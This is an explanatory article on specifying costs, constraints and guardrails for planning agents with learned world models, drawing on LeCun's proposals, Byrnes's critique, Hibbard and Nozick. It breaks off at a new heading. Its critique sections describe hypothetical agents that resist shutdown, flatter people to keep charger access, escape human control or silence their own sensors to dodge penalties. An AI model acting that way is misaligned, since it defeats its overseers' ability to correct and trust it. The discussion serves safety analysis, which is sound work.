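# Specifying objectives and constraints for AI agents that plan with learned world models

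## How a planning agent uses a learned model of the world

A world model learns to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the startup AMI Labs, defined the term this way in an April 2026 lecture, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said engineers want world models because an agent that can predict the result of an action can use that prediction to plan.

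Besides the world model, a planning agent needs a planner and an objective. The planner uses the world model to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted score, and the objective determines that score. An objective written as something to minimise is called a cost function; a reward is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Designers may also impose constraints, which a plan must meet however good its score. The world model predicts a delivered parcel and a broken wrist in the same way. The planner favours the parcel only because of the objective and constraints, which people choose.

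### The planning loop

The agent repeats five steps.

1. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into a latent state, a set of numbers that stands for the situation.
2. The planner proposes many candidate action sequences. Each is H steps long, and H is the horizon.
3. The world model predicts the latent state after a candidate's first action, takes that prediction as its new starting point, predicts the next state, and so on to step H. Engineers call the result a rollout.
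4. The cost function scores every rollout.
5. The agent carries out the first action of the cheapest sequence, observes what happened, and goes back to step 1.

In symbols, write $z_t$ for the latent state at time $t$, $f$ for the world model and $C$ for the cost of one predicted state. The planner looks for

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1}=\arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{H} C(\hat z_{t+k}),\qquad \hat z_{t+k}=f(\hat z_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1}),\quad \hat z_t=z_t .$$

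The hats mark predictions. Every state in the sum is a forecast, and the real outcome enters only when the agent looks again.

In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, an agent computes a long plan, takes only the first action, and then plans again, because its forecasts can be wrong. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) plots its robot planner's scores for different sideways and forward moves in one reaching task. The right move was 10 centimetres to one side, but the planner gave its best score to a move of about 5. In the paper's reaching tests, the arm still ended within 4 centimetres of its target because each new camera image let the planner close some of the remaining distance. Replanning can correct errors of this kind, but it cannot undo a collision.

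### Searching for a cheap plan

A robot arm's move is often seven continuous numbers (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper), and a plan strings several moves together. A planner can't score every possible plan, so it usually samples some. A common technique is the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a few hundred action sequences at random from bell curves, one curve for each number it has to choose. The world model predicts the outcome of each sequence, and the cost function ranks them. The planner keeps the best few, shifts and reshapes the curves to match them, and draws again. After some rounds, the curves narrow around a plan that scores well but may not be the best.

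Planning with a learned model takes many predictions. To choose a single action, Assran and colleagues drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Their comparison system, which generates video using Nvidia's Cosmos, needed 4 minutes per action with a tenth of the samples. This difference in speed is a major reason to plan on latent states instead of generated video.

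A task can fail because of the search even when the model is sound. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) took three published world models, kept the costs and search budgets fixed, and changed only how the planner draws its samples. For one model on one task, the planner already drew 300 samples in each of 30 rounds, keeping the best 30 each time, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per plan. The two models that Yin and colleagues examined most closely read actions in groups of five, and in the training data for a block-pushing task, the actions within a group were much alike. The original planner drew the five actions independently, so their effects partly cancelled and only a fifth of the variation went into where the group led overall. Drawing one action per group and repeating it for all five steps cut the failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188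 episodes, so the search accounted for at least 55% of the original failures (the lower limit at 95% confidence is 38%).

Better search is not automatically safer, though. It also gets better at finding plans that the cost function wrongly rates as cheap.

### A robot arm that plans towards a photograph

A current planner of this type comes from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a family of world models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. A separate video encoder, which they left unchanged, turns each low-resolution camera image into a grid of 300 patches with 1,664 numbers apiece. The operator supplies one photograph of the finished task. The planner then runs the cross-entropy method to minimise

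$$\lVert \hat z_{t+H}-z_g\rVert_1 ,$$

where $z_g$ is the encoded photograph and the double bars add up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers.

This cost keeps only the last term of the sum in the general formula, so the states that the arm passes through on the way add nothing to it. A plan in which the arm brushes someone's hand halfway through would get the same score as one in which it doesn't, if both led to the same predicted final image.

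On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. Computing a plan of several steps took several seconds on multiple graphics processors. In simulation, Zholus and colleagues also put a kitchen appliance between the arm and its target. The arm got stuck behind the appliance with models below 300 million parameters, but went around it with larger ones. The planner's cost function has no term for the appliance. The arm goes around it because the larger models predict that a straight path will not reach the goal. The arm would presumably not go around an obstacle that gave way when pushed.

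*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 163 works, distinguishes planning with a world model from learning in imagination, which the Dreamer family of agents made well known. In learning in imagination, engineers run the model during training to generate imagined experience, then use that experience to train a policy, a function that maps situations directly to actions. The finished agent may never use the model again, though it can keep the biases of the imagined experience. An operator can change RoboJEPA's objective by giving it a new photograph, without retraining the world model. A policy usually learns its objective during training, so changing the objective means training it again.

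### Four choices

A planning agent's behavior depends on four choices that people make: what the model represents, the objective, the constraints, and how far ahead and how thoroughly the agent searches. For example, a hospital cart carrying medicines to a ward might have two routes. Route A takes 60 seconds and has a 10% chance of bumping a patient. Route B takes 90 seconds and has no risk. If time is the only objective, the cart takes route A, even if its world model predicts the 10% chance perfectly, because the objective includes no penalty for bumping a patient.

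A planner can use only the information its world model represents. A latent state compresses the agent's history, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can keep enough information for the task but too little for safety. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. If the cart's latent state records that something is in the corridor, but not whether it is a patient or a laundry bin, the planner cannot apply an objective about patients.

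Objectives come in several forms. In RoboJEPA, the objective is a photograph. The planner in *DexLatentWorld* (2026), another system for robot manipulation, minimises a task-specific geometric cost computed on the predicted positions of particles in the scene. LeCun has proposed building permanent safety terms, which he calls guardrails, into the agent.

A constraint can be specified separately from the objective. The planner in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) minimises a cost function for reaching the goal and separately requires every predicted state to pass a learned checker, with a margin for the world model's errors. The researchers trained the checker on simulated images labelled by a task-specific rule, such as a height threshold for a cube. People choose this rule separately and can change it without changing the goal. In the hospital cart example, a rule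 that forbids any route with a predicted bump risk above 1% leaves only route B, however much time route A would save. Some constraints have little to do with harm. Assran and colleagues capped each move of their robot arm at about 13 centimetres because larger moves were rare in the training data and the model predicted them less reliably.

A planning agent considers only the consequences that fall within its horizon. A cart that looks 30 seconds ahead ignores a bump at second 40. According to Assran and colleagues, longer horizons make planning harder because prediction errors accumulate along a rollout and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. In a comparison of planning times, their planner looked one step ahead. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the system switched between them at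 fixed times, after 4 steps and then after 10 more. Zholus and colleagues used no intermediate photographs, but the larger of their first models did not clearly do better on the obstacle task, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Larger models did better once the researchers trained them on rollouts of 10 steps instead of 2.

### Three failures behind one accident

Suppose the cart has bumped a patient. Wang and colleagues distinguish several ways a planner can arrive at a plan that leads to this collision, and we cannot tell from the collision alone which one happened.

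In a *specification error*, the objective and constraints omit the harm or state it wrongly. The cart whose only objective was time is a clear example. Its forecast was right, and it would still have taken route A with a better world model.

The objective may instead include the harm while the world model underestimates its probability. Suppose the hospital counts a bump as 600 seconds of delay. Route A now has an expected total of 60 + 0.10 × 600 = 120 seconds, route B still totals 90, and the cart takes B. If the world model puts the chance of a bump at 2% instead of 10%, route A appears to total 72 seconds and the cart takes A, even though the objective is right. Any estimate below 5% has the same effect.

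*Model exploitation* results from the planner's search for the plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose the cart can choose among route B and 200 small variations on route A, each with a true risk of 10%. The world model predicts that risk correctly for 199 of the variations, but it predicts no risk for the last, which runs through an alcove that the training data never covered. Averaged over the 200 variations, the model's error is a twentieth of a percentage point, which would look excellent in a test report. But the planner's estimates are 120 seconds for each of the 199 variations, 90 for route B and 60 for the alcove, so it picks the alcove every time, whereas a random choice among the variations would pick it about one time in 200.

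Yin and colleagues directly measured how often planning went outside the training data. When they combined their change in sampling with a different search method, which executes a single sampled plan, 35.4% of the five-step movements on the block-pushing task fell outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under the cross-entropy method. Success fell with the single-plan method and rose with the cross-entropy method, although both used the same world model.

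Exploitation and underestimation overlap, since the model also underestimates a harm in the alcove. The failure counts as exploitation if the search chose the plan because of that error. Wang and colleagues add that if the model had marked its forecast for the alcove as unreliable and the planner had ignored the mark, the fault would lie in how the planner uses uncertainty. They classify each failure by where something relevant to safety first went wrong, because the remedies differ. A specification error calls for a new cost term or constraint, while an underestimated harm calls for better data or a better model. To prevent exploitation, designers can keep the planner close to situations that the training data cover, or make it more cautious about uncertain forecasts. A sound plan can still cause an accident if the brakes respond late, which none of these remedies would prevent.

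Applying the rule requires records of what the model predicted, which alternatives the planner compared and what the machine did. Wang and colleagues find that studies of real systems often lack these records. They also note that experiments with safety costs test the specified costs but do not show that they cover every hazard. A benchmark can count violations of a cost that its designers wrote down, so it is much better at exposing harms that the model underestimates than harms that nobody listed.

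### Agents with no explicit world model

Many AI agents have no component that anyone built as a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the sufficiently general ones have learned one anyway. Their agent is a function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer alternatives, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent sees all of it, and some path leads from every state to every other. Anyone who can put goals to such an agent can then work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

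$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The examiner sets a goal that the agent can meet by repeating an action a fixed number of times and seeing a certain outcome either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these two options. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so the examiner can infer $P$ from the value of $k$ at which the agent's choice switches.

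If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 100 sub-goals, the formula limits the error on a transition with a 10% probability to about 4.5 percentage points. For a transition with a one-in-a-thousand probability, the limit is about 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could therefore be highly capable and have learned nothing about that transition. Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion about rare transitions in general, which include many serious accidents.

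They also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not learn any world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part, and showed that goals with just two alternatives are enough. Both proofs show that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with that model.

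In the lecture that Brown University reported, LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. If the theorem also holds in messier environments than the ones it covers, agents that succeed at long and varied goals are exceptions to his claim, whatever their architecture. Questions about harms that are omitted or badly modelled would then apply to far more systems than robots with planners.

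The remedies are harder to apply to an agent with an implicit model, which may have no separate cost function to amend and no list of candidate plans from which a constraint could remove the dangerous ones. Richens and colleagues suggest making such an agent safer by extracting its model, since several safety proposals need an accurate model to check plans against. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their extraction method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

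## Drives and guardrails built into the cost function

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that acts to minimise a built-in cost, with terms for its own upkeep, curiosity, the company of people and safety. The cost function is a separate part of the agent, which engineers could write, inspect and lock. This is a position paper and does not present a working system. LeCun has since argued that agents built this way would be safe by design.

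### Enforcement at run time

Developers make large language models safer by fine-tuning them on examples of good and bad answers. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zürich, LeCun (2026) argued that there will always be a prompt, called a jailbreak, that gets around this training. He said a planner must account for its guardrails in every output it produces, so "you can't jailbreak a system like this".

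Take the hospital cart. A nurse or a prankster can give it a new task, and that changes the part of the cost that measures progress. Nobody can change the guardrail part by talking to the cart. Whatever the request, the planner adds the cost of a predicted collision to each plan, and the cart carries out the plan with the lowest total. Fine-tuning has to prepare a model for the requests that people will make. A guardrail scores outcomes instead, and the same few bad outcomes can follow from any number of requests. (Developers also put filters around language models, so the contrast is less sharp than LeCun makes it.)

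LeCun's 2022 paper lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: program it directly, define an objective, train the agent to copy an expert, or infer an objective from what experts do. He prefers defining an objective to programming behaviour, partly because the designer has to describe only the result, and the agent can find another way to achieve it when conditions change. An agent that can predict the results of its actions can also avoid some dangerous experiments. A self-driving system without a world model may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, whereas a person can foresee the skid. In a lecture reported by Brown University, LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

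In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) applied the guardrail costs to every predicted state in a plan. This would cover the intermediate states that RoboJEPA's objective leaves out by scoring only the final image. He also put guardrails at every level of a hierarchical plan, in which a high-level step such as getting to the airport sets the goal for lower-level steps such as hailing a taxi. When the outcome is uncertain, the planner can prepare for the worst case instead of the average one.

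### The fixed cost, the critic and the configurator

The 2022 design has six modules. Perception, the world model and the actor do the work of the encoder, the world model and the planner in the planning loop, and a short-term memory stores states along with their costs. The remaining two, the cost module and the configurator, determine what the agent pursues. For an observed or predicted state $s$, the cost is

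$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s).$$

Each $IC_i$ is a fixed term of the *intrinsic cost*, each $TC_j$ is a learned term of the *critic*, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights.

The intrinsic cost holds the agent's drives. For a robot, LeCun lists equivalents of pain, hunger and fear, which respond to excessive force, dangerous heat or chemicals, high power use and a low battery. A legged robot might have a drive to stand and walk. The social drives include seeking human company, finding praise rewarding, and finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Curiosity and a drive to have visible effects on the world would give the world model more varied experience to learn from. The cost should also rise when the agent wields a dangerous tool. Meta AI's summary of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, says the cost should also rise when the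 agent violates hard-coded behavioural constraints.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, so that the agent's behaviour cannot collapse or drift towards something bad. If training could adjust the intrinsic cost to lower it, the easiest adjustment would be to make it zero everywhere, and the agent would then have no reason to do anything in particular.

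The critic forecasts the intrinsic cost beyond the planner's horizon. It learns from the agent's memory: it takes a past state $s_\tau$, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded some time $\delta$ later, and adjusts its forecast to reduce the error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

A cart that plans 30 seconds ahead could in this way assign a high cost to entering a corridor where it has often bumped into people, even if the collision would happen 40 seconds from now. But beyond 30 seconds, the protection depends on a learned estimate, and only the intrinsic cost is fixed.

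The configurator prepares the other modules for each task, sets subgoals, and adjusts the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. He suggests that it should change only the weights in the intrinsic cost, since more complex adjustments could make the drives, including the terms that implement guardrails, hard to control.

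Changing the weights can disable a guardrail even if its cost term stays the same. With a bump counted as 600 seconds of delay, the cart takes route B. If the configurator cuts the weight of the bump term by more than half, route A has the lower total cost. A builder could presumably lock the weights of the safety terms too. LeCun's argument about jailbreaks seems to require locked weights, because the configurator's settings depend on the task and people choose the task.

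The agent also has a fast mode, in which a policy maps the current state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. Planning is slow and the agent can plan only one task at a time, so LeCun has the policy learn to copy the planner's choices. In this mode the agent acts without first checking the action against the guardrails. Its safety therefore depends on how well the policy learned, and LeCun makes the same complaint about language models. He still included the fast mode in the ETH talk, where he said that a policy could handle a familiar action such as standing up from a chair. A cautious builder could have the planner check the policy's actions, but the agent would lose some of its speed.

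### What kind of limit a guardrail is

In LeCun's formulas, guardrails are penalties. The 2024 slides define them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and the planner minimises them together with the task cost, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. If a broken lift lengthened route B to 150 seconds, the cart would choose the 120-second route A, despite its 10% chance of hitting a patient, and the guardrail would be working as written. A constraint such as the earlier 1% limit would still rule out route A.

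In Zürich, LeCun said that the agent has to "obey and optimize" its guardrails. "Obey" suggests a constraint, while "optimize" suggests a penalty, and the difference matters most when the task is urgent. His architecture doesn't rule out constraints, and the planner in *Pixels to Proofs* already has one. The claim that a planner must respect its guardrails is much stronger if they are constraints than if they are penalties added to the cost.

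LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails to hard-wire, alongside many simple ones such as not running people over, in an August 2025 LinkedIn post answering Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI needs something like maternal instincts. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 slides give a formula for a guardrail.

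LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has made a similar promise. It aims to build systems that "are controllable and safe", according to a press release quoted in WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. The quoted sentence does not describe a guardrail or a test that one would have to pass. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun said that an unpublished advance is not research, because people who keep their work to themselves can fool themselves. By that standard, the safety of guardrails remains a hypothesis until someone publishes a guardrail cost that other researchers can try to break.

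LeCun included some of the difficulties in his 2024 list of problems to solve, such as learning cost modules and preventing bad plans in parts of the world that the model predicts poorly. He expected to solve the alignment problem, getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, by trial and error in sandboxed systems. He added that people already design objectives for humans and superhuman entities by making laws.

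### Drives that make control useful

Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed critique of the proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes works full time on how to write such cost functions for brain-like AI, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about the architecture. He argues that the drives on LeCun's list would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

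If hunger is a cost that rises when the battery is low, and the world model predicts that people might not recharge the agent, plans that secure access to a charger score better than plans that leave the decision to people. The agent might flatter the staff, or go somewhere it can recharge without asking. The same reasoning applies to pain, since people might damage the agent or fail to protect it, and to curiosity, since people might give it nothing new to do. Staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing others from changing the goal help an agent achieve almost any goal, a pattern researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Byrnes illustrates it with computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to avoid being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee.

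Byrnes objects to removing the three drives because an agent may not learn well without curiosity, and because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell lead to the same problem. He also does not think treating the agent well is enough. Good employees feel hunger and pain too, but most of them also care about other people. An agent that did not care about people might cooperate only as long as it benefited from doing so.

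In his slides, LeCun rejects the fear that robots will take over as a projection of human nature onto machines, and says that intelligence does not go together with a desire to dominate. He may be right, but Byrnes's argument doesn't need such a desire. Control is useful to the agent because it lowers the expected cost of a flat battery, and a thorough enough search will find plans that exploit this. The argument needs a world model that can predict people's decisions and a planning horizon long enough for control to help. Robot arms that plan a few steps ahead have neither. LeCun wants agents that can plan a trip from New York to Paris, though he told his audience in Zürich that nobody has yet shown how to do such hierarchical planning.

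Curiosity also conflicts with the guardrails more directly. As LeCun explained to Manyika, an agent that is uncertain what an action will do should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. But guardrails depend on predicted results, so they are least reliable for the uncertain actions that a curious agent seeks out. LeCun's list of open problems includes both curiosity-driven exploration and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. A builder would have to decide which uncertain actions are safe to try without relying on the agent's predictions of their results.

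### A drive for kindness

Guardrails could make a plan to seize the charger expensive, if someone knew how to write them. Byrnes's second argument is that nobody does. LeCun devotes only a few phrases to the social drives, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
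- Are people nearby experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in human company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

Engineers combine the ratings into one score, counting pain as negative, and train a neural network to predict that score for any frame. They then freeze the network and build it into the intrinsic cost.

Suppose the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips, so delirious that they thank it repeatedly. The network might give this scene the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and a score of zero for pain. Byrnes uses the example to show that a situation can score high on those questions without being anything a designer would want. He thinks some failure of this general kind is likely, though he doesn't predict this particular one.

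One reader of Byrnes's article objected that the example shows only a badly chosen objective. The reader suggested that a better one might score outcomes by how people today would judge them if properly informed and not manipulated. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's version is easy to improve, but he claims that no known version gives strong reason to expect a safe agent. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and that nobody knows what those lines are. Human kindness suggests that a solution exists, but he considers this weak evidence for machines, because kindness may also depend on having a human body and a childhood among people.

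LeCun's later proposal to hard-wire empathy and submission has the same gap. Even submission, which sounds simpler than kindness, would require a cost function that distinguishes a person's real instructions from those the agent obtained by pressure or deceit. Simple guardrails are easier to specify. Engineers can define a dangerous force or a minimum distance from a person fairly precisely, and those limits may be enough for a hospital cart. Byrnes's objection applies most strongly to agents that can do scientific research or persuade people, because a short list of physical limits would miss most of the ways they could do harm.

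### Scores that fail where the planner looks

Byrnes's last technical argument concerns generalisation, meaning how a learned function behaves on inputs unlike its training examples. The network in the intrinsic cost has to score situations that no human rater ever saw, and the critic has to forecast the intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything in the agent's memory. Because the planner searches for low costs, it tends to find inputs for which either function's output is too low.

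Byrnes's example for the frozen network is an agent that gets a good score from films of happy people. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures raise the score far above that of any real scene. If people then try to switch the film off, the agent has a reason to stop them. His example for the critic is an agent that can invent new technology and therefore has a vast range of plans to choose from. If the critic wrongly gives one strange plan an excellent score, a thorough search will find it.

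This resembles the cart's choice of the alcove, except that a better world model would have solved the cart's problem. A better model would not help with the heroin ward or the odd textures, because the agent predicts both correctly but scores them wrongly. These are specification errors, and the search makes them matter more than their rarity suggests.

One fix is to add a penalty for plans that lead into unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn new things and do research, which would matter much more for an artificial scientist than for a hospital cart. He also suggests that the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect if researchers could read the trained critic well enough to compare the agent's motivations directly with the designers' intentions.

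LeCun would build systems first and correct them in a sandbox, while Byrnes, who compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, would halt the rest of the work until someone knows how to make that species care about people. Byrnes offers thought experiments and no measurements, so he shows that the proposal has a gap but not how often real agents would fail because of it. His argument still weakens the case for the sandbox. If an agent fails only in situations unlike those in its past, tests in familiar situations will not reveal the failure, and correcting its response to one strange input will not correct its responses to others. Yoshua Bengio would avoid the problem by building predictors with no goals.

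### Sensor readings and modelled states

Another reader objected that Byrnes had misread the design, and that the intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not raw images. This matches the 2022 paper, where LeCun's cost module takes either the state that perception produces or a future state that the world model predicts. The film of happy people might then no longer appeal to the agent, since a good latent state would record that the agent is looking at a screen.

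Byrnes replied that both generalisation problems remain, though the one in the frozen network might become less severe. Labelling could get harder because latent states may contain information about how the agent is interpreting a scene, which human raters can't read. For example, if someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right label might depend on which of the two the latent state represents.

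This exchange depends on what a cost refers to. Suppose the cart has a contact sensor in its bumper. Its designers could base the cost of a bump on the sensor's signal or on the world model's estimate that the cart has hit a patient. The two costs are the same until the cart can interfere with its own sensor. Suppose padding the bumper takes 5 seconds and stops the sensor from detecting any bumps, but protects no one.

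| Plan | Time | Total if the cost counts sensor signals | Total if the cost counts predicted hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60 s | 120 s | 120 s |
| Route A with the sensor silenced | 65 s | 65 s | 125 s |
| Route B | 90 s | 90 s | 90 s |

If the cost function penalizes sensor signals, the best plan is to silence the sensor with padding and take the risky route. A more accurate world model makes this worse, because it predicts more reliably that the padding will work. If the cost function penalizes predicted hits instead, padding the sensor only wastes 5 seconds, and the cart takes route B.

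Bill Hibbard proposed the second kind of cost in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and had argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes would use the box. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations, then computes utility (a score to maximise) from the state of that model. With the delusion box, the agent could control what it observed, but its utility would still depend on its model of the world outside the box.

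Hibbard acknowledged that this solution has limitations. The agent has to learn its model, so the designers cannot identify the part that represents a patient in advance. They have to describe what they mean beforehand and then match the description to some structure in the finished model. The description relies on assumptions about the world, so the method will not work in every conceivable environment, although he expected it to work for machines designed to act in the physical world.

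A cost computed from latent states can still fail to refer to the world in Hibbard's sense. RoboJEPA's cost compares latent states, but its goal is an encoded photograph, so an arm that held a good print of that photograph in front of the camera might bring the latent state close to the goal without touching the object. Present-day arms are very unlikely to find such a plan, but only because their abilities are limited. Their training data contains nothing like it, and they plan only a few steps ahead. To do what Hibbard wanted, a latent state must keep track of facts that the camera can't currently see, including the fact that something is blocking the camera.

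### When the agent's concepts change

Byrnes also said in his reply that he did not understand how a fixed intrinsic cost was meant to work with a world model that keeps learning. As the model learns, the meaning of the latent states that the cost takes as input can change.

A result that LeCun described in Zürich shows how easily the problem can arise. His colleagues proved that an encoder trained in one particular way recovers the variables behind the data "up to a rotation", assuming those variables follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. The encoder finds the right information but may mix it differently among its output numbers. Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the battery charge. After retraining, a quarter-turn could put the battery charge, with its sign reversed, where the distance used to be. A world model trained on the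 new numbers would predict just as well as before, but a fixed cost that reads the first number as distance would now respond to the battery charge.

Engineers can repair this case by running the old and new encoders on the same images, working out the rotation, and undoing it before passing the state to the cost function. Peter de Blanc examined a harder case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology, in his sense, is the set of states or things that an agent's model contains. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal defined on the old states may have no definite meaning on the new ones, and the agent has to work out what its goal is now before it can plan.

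Suppose the cart's first world model has a single state for "person in the way", and the cost of hitting one is 600 seconds. A later model distinguishes a nurse who will step aside, a patient who can't, and a reflection in a glass door. The old cost function doesn't define a cost for each of these new states. De Blanc looks for a mapping between the two models that makes their predicted state transitions agree as closely as possible, then uses it to carry the utilities across. If the reflection corresponded 30% to "person in the way" and 70% to "corridor clear", its cost would be 30% of 600 seconds, or 180 seconds.

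The mapping depends on how things behave, which may not reflect why they matter. On a trolley, a sedated patient and a pile of laundry move in much the same way, so a match based on movement might give them similar costs. De Blanc offered his method as a possible approach to a problem that still needed a well-defined solution.

A builder can avoid the crisis by freezing the encoder, as the RoboJEPA team did, but then the agent can't acquire new concepts. As a compromise, one reader of Byrnes's article suggested changing the high-level parts of the world model only between versions of the agent, and perhaps very little in any five years, so that people and their interpretability tools could keep up. Another option is to keep the labelled examples fixed and retrain the cost on them whenever the encoder changes. The learned checker in *Pixels to Proofs* could be updated this way, because its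 labels are attached to images rather than latent states. The retrained cost would still have to generalise beyond the examples, and someone would need permission to install it, which LeCun's ban on outside modification rules out.

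## Moral and legal rules as limits on plans

The philosopher Robert Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that people have rights, and that there are things nobody may do to them. He called these limits side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains them with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B. If A's goal were to minimise murders, A should kill B, since one murder is fewer than three. A side constraint instead limits A's own conduct, so A may not kill B even though more murders will happen overall.

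Designers can require a planner to minimize a harm overall or forbid it from causing that harm itself. Suppose five badly programmed hospital carts are each about to knock down a patient, and a well-programmed cart can stop them only by knocking down a patient itself. If its cost function counts all the patients knocked down in the building, the plan with the lowest cost is to knock one down. If the hospital forbids every plan in which this cart knocks someone down, the planner discards that plan before it compares scores.

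Nozick based side constraints on the fact that people lead separate lives. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When A kills B to save three others, B suffers all the harm and gets no benefit. Nozick said that talk of an overall social good hides this. According to the encyclopedia entry, the argument is incomplete, because a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a social being that gains from B's death and can instead hold that it is rational to minimize total harm, whoever suffers it. The entry also notes that Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

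### One breach to prevent five

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. If killing is so wrong that a person may not do it even for a good end, it seems odd that the person should let three killings happen rather than commit one. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) covers the main replies.

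One reply is that wrongs don't add up. Each wrong is a wrong to somebody, and nobody suffers the sum of three murders, so three are not worse than one in any way that could justify killing B. But if wrongs to separate people don't add up, harms to them presumably don't either. Few deontologists accept the consequence that there is no reason to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one.

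A more popular reply is that the duty is personal. Parents have a duty to look after their own children, not to maximise the number of well-cared-for children in the world. In the same way, A has a duty not to kill, and W's murders are breaches of W's duty. Critics find this self-regarding, because A avoids doing wrong while the world gets worse. The reply also doesn't cover the case of a person who can avoid five breaches of their own by committing one now. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* discusses this case. It rejects the view that people may break a rule to minimise their own total breaches, and proposes that a constraint applies to a particular agent at a particular time.

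Nozick's own answer is that if A were permitted to kill B to prevent other murders, neither B nor anyone else would have the status of being inviolable. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz suggested that such a rule gives a reason to obey it and also disqualifies some of the reasons for breaking it. The number of lives saved would then not count in favour of killing B at all. According to the encyclopedia, this idea needs much more defence and the paradox remains unsolved.

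A planning agent may be able to avoid several later breaches of a rule only by committing one now. Suppose an agent that is forbidden to hit people controls a cart whose brakes are failing on a ramp. It can steer into one person now or roll on into five people at the bottom. A planner that minimises breaches over its planning horizon hits the one person. A planner that discards every plan containing a breach has no plan left. If the rule covers only the next action, the cart rolls on and hits the five later. The designer therefore has to decide what period the rule covers.

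An engineering argument also supports side constraints, and it doesn't depend on solving the paradox. The argument for letting the good cart knock a patient down depends on a forecast that five other accidents will follow if it does nothing. The accident it would cause is immediate, but the five it would prevent come later in the rollout, after prediction errors have accumulated. If a planner may weigh the one accident against the five, any error that exaggerates the five can become a reason to hurt someone, and the search is good at finding such errors. A person who thinks that A should kill B could therefore still want the cart to follow a side constraint. The argument is weaker where the forecasts are reliable.

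### Maximising reward under a limit

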